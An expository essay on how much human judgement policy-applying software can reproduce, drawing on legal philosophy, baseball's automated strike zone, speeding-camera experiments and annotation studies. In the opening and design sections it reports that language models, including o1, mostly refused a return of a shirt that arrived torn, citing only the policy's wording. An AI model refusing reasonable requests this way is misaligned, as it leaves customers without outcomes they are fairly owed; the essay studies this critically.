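# Human judgement in automated rule enforcement: how far it can be put back into AI systems that apply policies

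## What a written rule leaves to the person applying it

Automated rule enforcement is the use of software, called a policy-applying system, to decide whether a case complies with a rule. Social media companies use it on posts, retailers on refund requests, and public agencies on benefit claims. Clerks, officials and moderators did this work before and still do much of it. They rarely just match a rule's words to the facts; they also use judgement, and anyone who builds a policy-applying system has to ask how much of that judgement the software can reproduce.

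Suppose a shirt company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer asks a service agent to take back a shirt that arrived torn. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put this case to people and to language models. Most of the people would have processed the return, while the models mostly refused.

An agent who handles the request well may be doing up to four things. One is judging the facts when they are doubtful. The photo shows a small split at the seam, which could be a manufacturing fault or a week's wear, and the policy doesn't define how big a split must be to count as damage.

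The policy's wording is also ambiguous. "Original condition" could mean the shirt's condition when it left the factory or when the customer took it out of the parcel. An agent who asks what the policy is for (presumably, to stop people wearing a shirt for a month and sending it back) will lean towards the second reading, under which the return complies.

Another agent may find that reading strained, accept that the policy's words exclude the shirt, and refund the money anyway because the customer did nothing wrong. This agent has made an exception, which is a decision not to apply a rule to a case that its words cover. The customer gets the same money either way, but a new reading settles what the policy means for every later torn shirt, whereas an exception leaves the meaning unchanged and raises the question of who may make the next one.

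The agent also chooses how to respond. DiSorbo and colleagues asked for a yes or a no, but a real agent can send a replacement, offer store credit, reduce the price or ask for a better photo before deciding. Applying a rule with nuance means settling borderline facts, interpreting the words by their purpose, making exceptions and choosing a proportionate response.

The company could have added a clause for goods that arrive damaged, but it would then have run into another gap. DiSorbo and colleagues borrow an explanation from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would state everyone's obligations in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short because negotiating over every contingency costs too much and people cannot think of them all. Some gaps are deliberate. An athlete who knows about an old injury, for example, may avoid asking for an injury clause because asking would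 reveal it.

### Rules, standards and discretion

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. The lawmaker has decided in advance how fast is too fast, and the police officer only has to measure the speed. A duty to drive reasonably is a standard, which leaves the person applying it to judge what is reasonable in each case. Montana had a law of this sort in the 1990s, requiring only that driving be "reasonable" and "prudent", until a court struck it down in 1998. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, cites it as a law so vague that it may have no clear cases on its words alone.

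In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) distinguishes rules from standards by whether lawmakers decide their content before anyone acts or judges decide it afterwards. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might ban the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide later which ones those are. The difference is a matter of degree, because if everyone knows that the court will follow a particular government study, the standard works almost exactly like a list.

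Platform policies fall on the same scale. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, describes layers of documents, from broad platform-wide principles to detailed guidelines for annotators, the people who classify example posts. A public ban on hate speech can therefore be a standard for users but something close to a rule for annotators, who have detailed guidelines for applying it.

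Kaplow argues that rules can be subtler than standards. A tax code, for example, draws far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked only what a taxpayer ought to pay. A rule can be as detailed as its drafter is willing to make it, and it can also set different responses for different cases. If a regulator sets a single penalty for many pollutants, based on their average harm, the worst polluters are penalised too little and the mild ones may give up worthwhile activities. A system that can only allow or refuse has the same problem, because it can't adjust its response to the degree of harm.

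A rule cannot adjust to something its drafter failed to foresee. It will be over-inclusive, covering cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive, missing cases that its purpose gives reason to cover. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats both as concerns to weigh when choosing between the two forms. The shirt policy has both faults, since it shuts out the customer whose shirt arrived torn and lets through the customer who wore the shirt to a wedding, washed it and folded it perfectly.

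Discretion is the freedom of the person applying a rule to choose how, or whether, to enforce it. Standards grant it openly, while rules seem to withhold it, but someone in the system usually still has some, though perhaps not the first official to apply the rule. On 21 July 1986, a Vermont state senator named Hunter delivered his nominating petition at 5:03 p.m., three minutes after the statutory deadline. The county clerk rejected it, saying, "I have no intention of breaking the law, not for Jesus Christ himself." Hunter went to court, alleging that the clerk's office had wrongly told him to bring the petition in person and that he would otherwise have filed earlier that day. The statute made no provision for this, but he won, apparently because of an earlier Vermont decision in favour of citizens whom officials had misled.

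Schauer (1988), who tells this story in *Formalism*, adds that even without the earlier decision, an American judge could have found for Hunter by creating the principle on the spot, and that no lawyer would have thought it odd. Judges could therefore add new grounds for an exception.

Formalism is deciding by the words of the rule alone, without weighing its purpose or the fairness of the result. Most lawyers use the term as an insult. Schauer thinks the insult covers two complaints. The first is that a judge had a choice but pretended the words left none, as a judge would have done by ruling against Hunter and citing only the deadline. The second is that the legal system really does leave the official no choice. People can confuse the same two problems when software applies a rule. If a customer is told that a return "does not meet the policy", the company may have decided to allow no exceptions,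 or it may have allowed them and the system failed to make one, and the two problems need different remedies.

### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have used one invented rule to argue about where reading ends and judgement begins. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a law against taking a vehicle into a public park. The law plainly forbids an automobile, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate a rule, but that around this core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Deduction cannot settle these cases, because someone must first decide whether, for example, a roller skate is a vehicle. Cases do not arrive "neatly labeled, creased, and folded",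 and the person who decides must take responsibility for the decision. Hart thought that one such decision is better than another in light of some idea of what the law ought to be.

Hart mainly wanted to defend the idea that rules have a core of settled meaning. The American legal realists had been stressing how little rules settle, and Hart thought they had focused too much on hard cases.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged the idea of the core itself, arguing that easy cases are easy only because everyone already knows roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out of the park whether the aim is quiet or safety, so people don't notice that they have considered the aim. Fuller then imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Neighbours who think it an eyesore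 invoke the vehicle rule. The rule's wording seems to cover the truck, but few people would suppose that the rule was ever about memorials, so it is unclear whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra.

Fuller had another example, which is less discussed but better. A statute fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station five dollars. Police bring two men before the judge. One is a passenger who was waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train, sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but was arrested before he fell asleep. Read literally, the statute is over-inclusive because it convicts the passenger, and under-inclusive because it acquits the man with the pillow. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the man with the pillow and frees the passenger has been unfaithful to the law, and he clearly expects the answer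 no.

Schauer prefers the station example because an opponent can always say that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but can't deny that a snoring man is asleep. He also thinks that Fuller spotted a real problem but explained it badly. If words had no meaning apart from their purpose, the truck would puzzle nobody. It raises a question under the vehicle rule that a memorial bed of poppies would not, because a truck is a vehicle.

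In the roller skate case, the official has to choose an interpretation because the rule's words are unclear. With the sleeping passenger, the words are clear but applying them gives a bad result, so the official has to decide whether to depart from them. A legal system can reasonably forbid such departures. Schauer, in defending a moderate formalism, accepts some bad results in order to stop judges, bureaucrats or police officers from rewriting a rule whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they know better.

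Hart suggested in a later book, *The Concept of Law*, that rules always stay open to exceptions that nobody can list beforehand. Schauer answers that common-law judges think this way, but law in general does not require it. Hart eventually conceded a point in the other direction, that a legal system could define a rule's core by its purpose instead of its plain words. The remaining question is largely how much power to give the people who apply rules, and a company faces it again when it decides what its software may do. A system that never makes exceptions might be incapable of making them, or its owner might have good reason not to want them.

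In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argues that general laws sometimes need correcting, and he calls the correction equity. All law is universal, he says, but no universal statement is correct about some things. The lawmaker knows this and settles for a rule that is right in most cases. When the rule gets a case wrong, the person applying it should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been present and known of the case. Aristotle compares such a ruling to the lead measure that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. He attributes the error to the nature of practical affairs rather than to the law or the lawmaker, so more careful drafting would not cure it.

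This gives the judge less freedom than it may seem to, because the judge asks what this lawmaker would have written and sets personal preferences aside. That partly addresses Schauer's worry, although nobody can check the answer with an absent lawmaker. Aristotle also describes the equitable person as someone who takes less than his share even with the law on his side, which fits the shirt company rather well.

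### Three designs for a policy-applying system

Engineers have three main ways to build software that applies a policy, and people put their judgement into each at a different point.

In the simplest approach, software detects facts and a fixed instruction turns them into a verdict. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a platform that builds a detector for dehumanising speech and adds a rule that any such speech is a violation. At the shirt company, one program would look for tears, stains and missing tags in the customer's photo, and another would refuse the return if the first found any.

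The detector is usually a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. To train it, people label thousands of example photos as torn or not torn. The program predicts a label for a photo, compares it with the human one, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make its next prediction slightly more accurate. After many rounds, it can score unlabelled photos, say from 0 for surely intact to 1 for surely torn. Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system treats a shirt as torn. At 0.5, the system will catch most tears but also flag some creases and shadows. Raising the threshold to 0.9 will make it flag fewer creases but miss more tears.

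A false positive is a case that the system treats as a violation but the chosen human standard allows, such as a crease mistaken for a tear. Whether a decision is a false positive therefore depends on which standard is chosen. Refusing the shirt that arrived torn is correct under the literal words of the policy, but it is a false positive if the standard is what most people in the study by DiSorbo and colleagues would do.

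In this design, people use their judgement before the customer gets in touch, when they pick the facts to detect, label the photos and write the if-then line. The labellers settle borderline facts without knowing how their answers will be used, and this affects what they say. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people say more readily that a feature is present than that someone has broken a rule about that feature, so a system built on the factual answers finds too many violations. Only the person who writes the logic can take the policy's purpose into account. An exception exists only if someone foresaw it and wrote another line for it, and that line may need a fact that the detector cannot supply. For example, a photo shows that a shirt is torn but not when it tore. The design does let the company trace exactly which detected fact led to the refusal.

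A company can instead train a classifier on people's verdicts. Palla and colleagues describe this as the long-standing industry standard for moderation. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators apply them to example posts, and the classifier trained on those labels flags new posts by itself, while the company keeps refining it with fresh data. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) report in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that nearly every big social media platform now screens posts with classifiers first, while people mostly review edge cases and appeals or label training data.

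For the shirt company, the labels would be experienced agents' past decisions to refund or refuse, which would reflect their leniency over damaged parcels. The labels can capture both purposive readings and exceptions, provided that the guidelines left agents free to use them rather than requiring them to follow the letter of the rules. They can capture degrees of response only if they allow more than two answers.

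Much is then lost between the label and the finished classifier, because annotators disagree and the system has to give one answer. Balagopalan and colleagues collected 20 judgements on each item and worked with the share of people who saw a violation. Somebody therefore has to decide how large that share must be, as well as set a threshold for the classifier's scores. If 8 out of 20 people think an outfit breaks a dress code, it is allowed with a cut-off of one half but forbidden with a cut-off of one third.

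A bare verdict also comes without its reasons, so the classifier has to infer from resemblance alone why a case was decided as it was. Course notes for *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) show the danger with human judges. Suppose the judges notice that every past case under the vehicle rule involved something with four wheels that normally travels on land and can carry a person. If they take those features as the test, the park bans wheelchairs and admits helicopters. A classifier trained on the same cases could easily settle on the same features. It may also go on learning from a policy the company has dropped, because relabelling old data after a change in guidelines is often impractical, as Palla and colleagues note.

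The newest design does without the labelled cases. A large language model learns by predicting the next words in enormous quantities of text, and its users then steer it with a prompt, the text they give it as input. In policy-as-prompt, the company puts the written policy and the case into the prompt and asks for a decision, sometimes with a few examples of what does and does not break the policy. Meta's Llama Guard takes in a list of safety categories and marks posts as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from 2025, reasons over whatever policy a developer supplies and explains its decision. A company can change its policy by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

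In principle, this design allows for every part of nuance. A prompt can state the policy's purpose, permit exceptions and list the possible responses, and the model can read the customer's whole message, whereas a tear detector gets only the photo. But the model may not use all of this information. OpenAI's o1, one of the models that DiSorbo and colleagues tested, refused the torn shirt. The only reason it gave was that the shirt was not in its original condition, and it did not address who had torn it.

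Policy-as-prompt removes the annotators who used to work between the written policy and its enforcement. They tested a draft policy on invented scenarios, argued about the ambiguous parts and sent it back for repair, and one annotator's misreading mostly averaged out among thousands of labels. Palla and colleagues point out that the prompt now has to capture all the policy's nuances by itself, with no dataset to smooth over errors. They also cite experiments in which trivial changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs or changing capitalisation, altered how well models performed. Those experiments predate the current models, which may well be less sensitive to such changes.

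Neumann and colleagues add that instructions from the firm that built the model outrank those from the firm using it, so a shop's returns policy ranks below instructions the shop did not write. They conclude that a prompt alone cannot guarantee how the system will behave, and that a language model should only assist human decisions because it cannot take responsibility for its own. Their paper is a short argument with no experiment, and knowing that there is no guarantee does little to help a company estimate how often the system will go wrong.

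Palla and colleagues write that it is hard to see how a model has understood a prompt, so checking often means comparing its decisions with human labels or expert judgements. A company that adopted the design to avoid collecting labels therefore still has to collect some, and to decide what to ask the people who supply them.

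## The rule as written and the rule as people enforce it

Before the shirt company collects any labels, it has to decide whether the system should follow the wording of its returns policy or the usual practice of its experienced agents. Legal scholars have had terms for this distinction since 1910, when Roscoe Pound contrasted the law on the books (its text) with the law in action (what officials do with it).

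People who tried to automate baseball's strike zone and the speed limit found that they could not build either system from the text of the rule alone. Both rules call only for a measurement, and the gap between a rule as written and as enforced should be smallest for rules of that kind.

### The strike zone

In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher. If the batter doesn't swing, an umpire behind the catcher calls the pitch a strike or a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls give him a walk, a free advance to first base. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone. The rulebook defines this zone as the space above home plate from just below the batter's kneecap to midway between his shoulders and the top of his trousers. The zone is invisible, and its size can change from one pitch to the next because both heights depend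 on how the batter stands when he is ready to swing.

This definition leaves very little to interpret, yet Major League Baseball (MLB) spent seven years working out how to automate it. The league began trials of its Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) in lower leagues in 2019 and brought it into regular major-league games in 2026. For *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans, attended games and umpire camps, and read the league's documents. They found that the league had automated a different zone from the one in its rulebook.

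ABS tracks the ball with twelve high-speed cameras and checks whether it crosses a flat, upright rectangle at the middle of home plate. The rectangle is as wide as the plate, 17 inches, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. For a six-foot batter, that is about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground, however low he crouches.

The league tested a stance-based zone in 2023 but replaced stance with height because its tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, and executives worried that the data might be unreliable.

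It replaced the box with a rectangle for a different reason. The first automated zone, in 2019, was three-dimensional like the rulebook's, and players complained about it, especially about its calls on curveballs. A curveball drops sharply as it crosses the plate, so it can clip the bottom of the box at the front edge and be below it a few inches later. That pitch is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires rarely called it one. In 2021 the league tried a rectangle at the front of the plate, which had the same problem because these curveballs passed through it too.

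Throughout the trials, the league asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes. One executive recalled umpires warning that if they called one of these pitches a strike, the dugouts would "go crazy" and nobody would believe the call. By 2023 the league had moved the rectangle to the middle of the plate, where a curveball of this kind has already dropped below it.

The league thus adjusted the machine to reproduce umpires' calls using geometry alone, by finding a position for the rectangle at which a measurement gave the same answer as the umpires. This was possible because umpires departed from the rulebook consistently, in a simple physical pattern. A refund agent's leniency is unlikely to follow such a simple pattern.

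The league chose the two percentages for commercial reasons. It wanted more balls in play, because fans like action, and hoped to find a zone that reduced both strikeouts and walks. It tried tops between 51% and 56% of the batter's height and bottoms of 27% and 28%, and found that a smaller zone led to fewer strikeouts but more walks. The final percentages gave slightly fewer strikeouts in testing. The league chose them knowing that the zone differed from the rulebook's and was a little smaller than the one umpires were calling.

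It is harder to say whether umpires were right about the curveballs. Baseball introduced called balls and strikes in 1864 to stop teams from stalling. A team that was ahead could run out the daylight by throwing unhittable pitches or by missing hittable ones on purpose. The zone exists to pick out pitches that a batter can fairly be expected to hit. An umpire who won't call a strike on a curveball dropping towards the ground may be serving that purpose better than the rulebook does, much like Fuller's judge who frees the sleeping passenger. Or perhaps the pitch looks low from behind the plate, and generations of umpires have made the same mistake. Both explanations predict the same calls, so a system that copies those calls could be reproducing either good judgement or a visual error.

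Wang and colleagues think there is no true strike zone apart from the one that is enforced. They retell a joke in which one umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothin' until I call 'em." In their view, enforcement technology is like the third umpire because it defines the rule, so people should evaluate it by how players and fans experience it rather than by how closely it matches the written rule.

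In *The Concept of Law*, Hart considered and rejected a view close to the third umpire's. He argued that a scorer's ruling can be final without being infallible, and that the players are still following a scoring rule rather than the scorer's whims. That seems true of ABS as well. Wang and colleagues cite a newspaper report, based on league officials, that the tracking system's median error is 0.17 inches. J.T. Realmuto, a catcher for Philadelphia, says that umpires dislike losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch. Some of those umpires were probably right and the machine wrong, which would be impossible if the zone were whatever ABS reports. The advice to study people's experience is still good, since the league learned from players' complaints that the rulebook's box was unacceptable.

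### Why the players wanted challenges

The league also had to decide how often to use ABS. Under full automation, ABS called every pitch and relayed the result to the umpire through an earpiece. Under the challenge format, which the league adopted, the umpire calls every pitch and the batter, pitcher or catcher can appeal to ABS. A team that loses two appeals in a game cannot make any more. The challenge format reverses most schemes for human oversight, which let a person overrule the software.

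In a 2024 MLB survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred to have human umpires call pitches and ABS review challenged calls, 38% preferred human umpires alone and 8% preferred full automation. Fans were somewhat more favorable to full automation, at 47%, 30% and 23%. More people in both groups preferred fallible umpires alone to full automation, but the most popular option was to use ABS for challenges.

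Part of the explanation is pitch framing, in which a catcher subtly moves his glove so that a pitch outside the zone looks like a strike. Many people in baseball call this an art, though outsiders might call it cheating. Full automation would have made it useless. The challenge format keeps framing and adds another skill, knowing when to appeal. Umpires' preferences are less clear. Several executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would rather have full automation than face scrutiny on every call.

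*Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports 10,557 challenges in the 2026 season, or 4.35 a game, of which 5,686 succeeded. Players challenge only calls they think are wrong, so the 54% is not the umpires' overall error rate. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and batters 49%. Players also saved challenges for late in the game, since an unused challenge is worth nothing once the game is over. The first three innings averaged 1,005 challenges each over the season, with a 61% success rate, while the ninth had 1,366, with a 40% success rate.

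Most wrong calls stand. Verducci's *Eight Early Effects of ABS On MLB* reports that, early in the season, umpires called strikes on 861 pitches outside the zone. Batters' challenges reversed only 167 of those calls, or 19%.

ABS may have a larger effect on the calls that nobody challenges. *ABS is changing MLB umpire behavior more than anyone expected* (FanSided, 2026) reports that called strikes on pitches just outside the zone fell from 2.3% of all pitches in 2022 to 1.6% in 2025 and 1.5% in the first third of 2026. Most of the fall came before ABS was used in any regular-season major-league game, and the article concludes that umpires were adjusting in advance. That is plausible, although the figures can't rule out other causes, such as a change in how the league trains or grades umpires.

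Walks also rose, from 8.4% of plate appearances in 2025 to 9.6% in the first month of 2026, according to Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has created a massive unintended consequence* (2026). Pitchers usually throw less accurately in cold spring weather, but NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone* found a large increase even after adjusting for the time of year. It also reports that MLB had to rewrite its definition of the zone to accommodate the machine.

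If FanSided is right, the league set the machine to match the umpires' calls, the umpires then began to call more like the machine, and the league changed the written rule to match. A company that builds software to copy its staff's decisions should expect something similar, because staff may decide differently once they know the software will check them.

### Coding the speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti tested what happens when programmers turn a speed limit into code. They gave 52 programmers the speeds a car had recorded during an hour-long commute and the speed limits on the route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to detect violations and issue mock tickets.

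According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at the US Military Academy at West Point and had two weeks for the task. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent, which meant tolerating minor violations. A third group worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

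Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that students' programs for enforcing a speed limit issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Two years later, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in the hour, about one every seven seconds. The same route never had more than two police cars on a given day, and often had none. Students who had coded the letter of the law noticed that their programs were far harsher than a police officer, who would usually let a driver go 5 or 10 miles per hour over.

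The 500 tickets came from an assumption about how to count offences, not from the literal wording of the speed limit, which doesn't specify how many offences a driver commits by staying above it for ten minutes. The question seldom comes up with an officer and a speed gun, because the officer takes one reading and writes one ticket. A sensor that takes a reading every second would produce 600 readings in those ten minutes, and the programmer has to decide whether to count them as 600 offences or one. Counting them as one fits the wording just as well. With the assumption used, a sensor that took readings twice as often would have roughly doubled the number of tickets.

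The experiment is therefore good evidence that a numerical rule can leave important choices to whoever codes it. It is weaker evidence of how much software enforcement differs from human enforcement, because the students had no legal training and no police officers judged the same drive for comparison. The researchers suggested that legislators or police forces should write a software specification and test it rigorously, which would at least move the choices from programmers to people with the authority to make them.

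The drive also showed a reason for leniency other than mercy. On hilly roads, the car exceeded the speed limit even with cruise control set exactly at it. A driver can't control speed precisely enough to avoid every brief violation, so a margin of a few miles per hour makes the law possible to obey. *Strict-ish liability?* treats this as a justification for a buffer zone and distinguishes it from cases where people simply prefer an official to have some discretion.

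A buffer is easy to automate. Wang and colleagues note that many speed cameras already fine drivers only above a threshold several miles per hour over the posted limit, partly to allow for measurement error and partly because police officers don't ticket people for going one mile per hour over. The city of Garfield Heights, Ohio, told the public that its cameras would ticket drivers who were 11 miles per hour over, then discovered that it had also ticketed people at 10 over. Techdirt's *Ohio Town Refunds 980 Speed Camera Tickets* (2010) reports that the city refunded almost $100,000. All 980 tickets were correct under the posted limit, but the city chose to follow the threshold it had announced.

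### The case against perfect enforcement

Perfect enforcement means detecting and punishing every violation of a rule. Police officers could never do this for speeding, but cameras and sensors might. Legal scholars have debated since the 2000s whether perfect enforcement is desirable. Hartzog and colleagues argue that it is not, partly because lawmakers wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be expensive and therefore patchy.

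Suppose the fine for speeding is $150 and the police catch one speeding trip in a hundred. Speeding then costs a driver an average of $1.50 a trip. If a camera catches every speeding trip, the average cost rises a hundredfold to $150, without any legislature having voted for the increase.

The legislature could respond by lowering the fine or raising the limit. Perfect enforcement might even improve the law by forcing lawmakers to choose a limit they mean. But politics may prevent this. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren describes a Maryland motorway with a posted limit of 55 miles per hour, where anyone driving that slowly would risk being hit from behind. He suggests calling strict laws with limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", because the strict text satisfies the activists who demanded it. Officials who benefit from the gap between text and practice won't hurry to close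 it. This is a reason not to automate old rules without revising them, but it leaves open whether to automate a rule with a sensible limit and a proportionate fine.

Hartzog and colleagues also argue from circumstances that designers cannot foresee, such as a driver speeding to get someone to hospital. For many crimes the law recognises a necessity defence, which excuses a person who broke the law to prevent a greater harm. A camera that does not account for the emergency therefore fails to apply the law on the books, which in this case agrees with humane practice.

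This argument is harder to answer than the one about penalties, because a lower fine doesn't help the driver with the emergency. But its factual premise is dated. In 2015, Hartzog and colleagues had in mind programs that always react to the same input in the same way and use only what their sensors record. A language model could at least process the driver's explanation, though it might not give it proper weight.

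They also worry about civil disobedience. Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King broke laws for moral reasons, which they could not have done in a society where nobody could break a law. The argument applies much better to prevention than to punishment. People who commit civil disobedience often act openly and accept the penalty, so reliable detection would not stop them, but a device that makes the act impossible would. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, the legal scholar Michael Rich examined one such device, an interlock that stops a car from starting if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. A filter that blocks a social media post before anyone reads it is closer to the interlock than to a speeding ticket.

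Hartzog and colleagues propose that governments conserve inefficiency. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that when a government automates one of these, it should keep or add human effort in another. If cameras handle surveillance, for example, a person should review what they flag.

Inefficient enforcement is a poor substitute for judgement, however. When the police catch one speeding trip in a hundred, a parent driving to the hospital and a driver showing off to friends have the same chance of getting away with it. Patchy enforcement makes a harsh law bearable on average, but it doesn't direct the leniency to those who deserve it. A human reviewer could take the drivers' reasons for speeding into account, but could also treat them differently because of their race.

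### Who receives the leniency

In Florida, the fine for speeding jumps at ten miles per hour over the limit. Officers often do faster drivers a favour by writing down nine, so the records show far more tickets at exactly nine over than real driving would produce. Goncalves and Mello (2021) used this spike in *A Few Bad Apples?* to measure who gets the favour from the Florida Highway Patrol.

Groups of drivers may differ in how fast they go, so a difference in their tickets doesn't necessarily mean that officers treat them differently. Goncalves and Mello therefore estimated how fast each group drove from the tickets of officers who showed no sign of giving discounts. Against that baseline, minority drivers were less likely than white drivers to get a discount. The researchers estimated that 42% of officers discriminated. Their data cover only people who received tickets, so the estimate leaves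 out any bias in deciding whom to stop or whom to let off with a warning.

None of these tickets would look unjust by itself. A driver going fifteen over is ticketed either accurately, for fifteen, or leniently, for nine. The unfairness appears only when someone compares thousands of tickets. A system that learned from these officers would learn the discrimination along with the discount, and a check for excessive harshness could miss the discrimination because every error in the records favors the driver.

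The risk of biased enforcement is the best reason for preferring strictness. A camera set to ticket everyone at 11 miles per hour over the limit does so regardless of the driver's face or accent. Hartzog and colleagues are suspicious of automation, but they accept that more consistent decisions can reduce the harm from bias. Schauer worries about officials who rewrite rules whenever they think they know better, and that worry becomes more pressing if they do so mostly to benefit people like themselves.

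But lenient enforcement can also treat people equally. Florida could end the disparity by recording every driver's true speed or by giving everyone the discount, and the choice depends on how heavy the fine ought to be. Strictness has the advantage only where leniency can't be made consistent, either because the circumstances vary too much to write down or because nobody trusts the people who would apply it. A tolerance of ten miles per hour is easy to give to everyone, but leniency for emergencies requires someone to decide what an emergency is and whom to believe.

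A strict rule also doesn't remove human choices. Somebody decides which streets get cameras and where to set the threshold, and a bad decision affects every driver who passes. Treating the parent and the show-off identically is also a questionable kind of equality, because the law itself recognises a difference between their cases.

A company or agency deciding whether to copy human leniency has to look at the grounds on which people were lenient. A ground is relevant if it bears on the purpose of the rule, the harm done or the person's fault. In speeding cases, relevant grounds include a trivial excess over the limit, a medical emergency and a speed sign hidden behind a tree. The driver's race, the officer's mood and a friendship between the driver and the officer are irrelevant.

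Many grounds are less clear. A customer who complains three times may get a refund that a quieter customer does not. Persistence is not evidence of who tore the shirt, though it may be weak evidence that the customer is sincere. In pitch framing, a catcher moves his glove to make a pitch look like a strike. The movement has no bearing on where the ball crossed the plate, so an umpire fooled by it grants strikes on an irrelevant ground. MLB kept this practice on purpose, because players and fans regard deceiving the umpire as part of the contest. A benefits office has no similar reason to reward applicants for knowing how to present a weak case.

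One rough test of a reason for leniency is whether the enforcer would defend it in public. Garfield Heights announced its tolerance and stuck to it, whereas no police force could defend being more lenient with white drivers. The enforcer has to be willing to defend the practice if challenged, but doesn't have to announce it in advance. A force might reasonably keep quiet about a tolerance of ten miles per hour, because drivers who know of it may treat it as the new limit.

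Applying the test requires knowing why a person was lenient, but a ticket for nine mph over the limit does not show whether the officer was responding to a sick child in the back seat or to the colour of the driver's skin. Statistical methods can help find patterns of leniency afterwards. Chen (2018) argues in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* that machine learning can be used to assess bias in the law, and Goncalves and Mello used the spike at nine to assess bias among police officers. These methods can show that one group has received less leniency than another, but not why a particular decision was made. MLB had an easier task, because it could ask umpires about a particular kind of pitch and test their answer in a few hundred games. An organisation that wants only the defensible part of its staff's leniency will usually have to collect new decisions and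 ask staff the reasons for them.

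## Seeing a fact and judging a violation: two kinds of training label

A company that wants new decisions from its refund agents could show them a customer's photo and ask whether the shirt is torn, or add the returns policy and ask whether the return breaks it. Answers to factual questions about an item are descriptive labels, and answers about whether the item breaks a stated rule are normative labels.

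If the policy excludes torn shirts and nothing else, asking whether a shirt is torn should lead to the same refusals as asking whether it breaks the policy. The factual question is more convenient because a label of "torn", unlike one of "breaks the policy", stays usable after the company rewrites its policy. Narrow questions can also help when people disagree about a broad one. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) first asked ten annotators whether TikTok comments were anti-immigrant. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.175, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively.

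Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether factual and normative questions lead to the same verdicts. According to Zewe's MIT News article *Study*, they had first noticed by accident that people's answers changed with the question, while collecting data for a project on how models justify their predictions.

### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes, and an item broke a code if it had any one of three features. They took the features from real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines.

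| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language |

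They avoided features that would require expert knowledge or a guess at someone's intentions, so the dress code does not mention "sexually provocative" clothes. Some features still require judgement. The pet code, for example, does not specify how big a dog must be to count as large.

Each code came with 2,000 photos or comments. The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each item, 20 people in the descriptive condition answered the three yes-or-no factual questions without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code to each person's answers, counting a yes to any question as a violation. Another 20 people, in the normative condition, read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Each item therefore had one score per condition,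 which was the share of the 20 people whose answers amounted to a violation.

Suppose one of the photos shows a school lunch of breaded chicken, a few carrot sticks and a carton of sweetened milk. In the descriptive condition, some people say it has a lot of fried food, others say it is high in sugar or short of vegetables, and 13 of the 20 say yes to at least one of these, so the lunch scores 65%. In the normative condition, 9 of the 20 say it breaks the code, so it scores 45%. A school that bars any meal scoring above 50% would bar this lunch if it used the descriptive labels but serve it if it used the normative ones.

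That example and its 20-point gap are invented, but the researchers found that the average absolute gap between an item's two scores was about 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and about 10 for clothing and comments.

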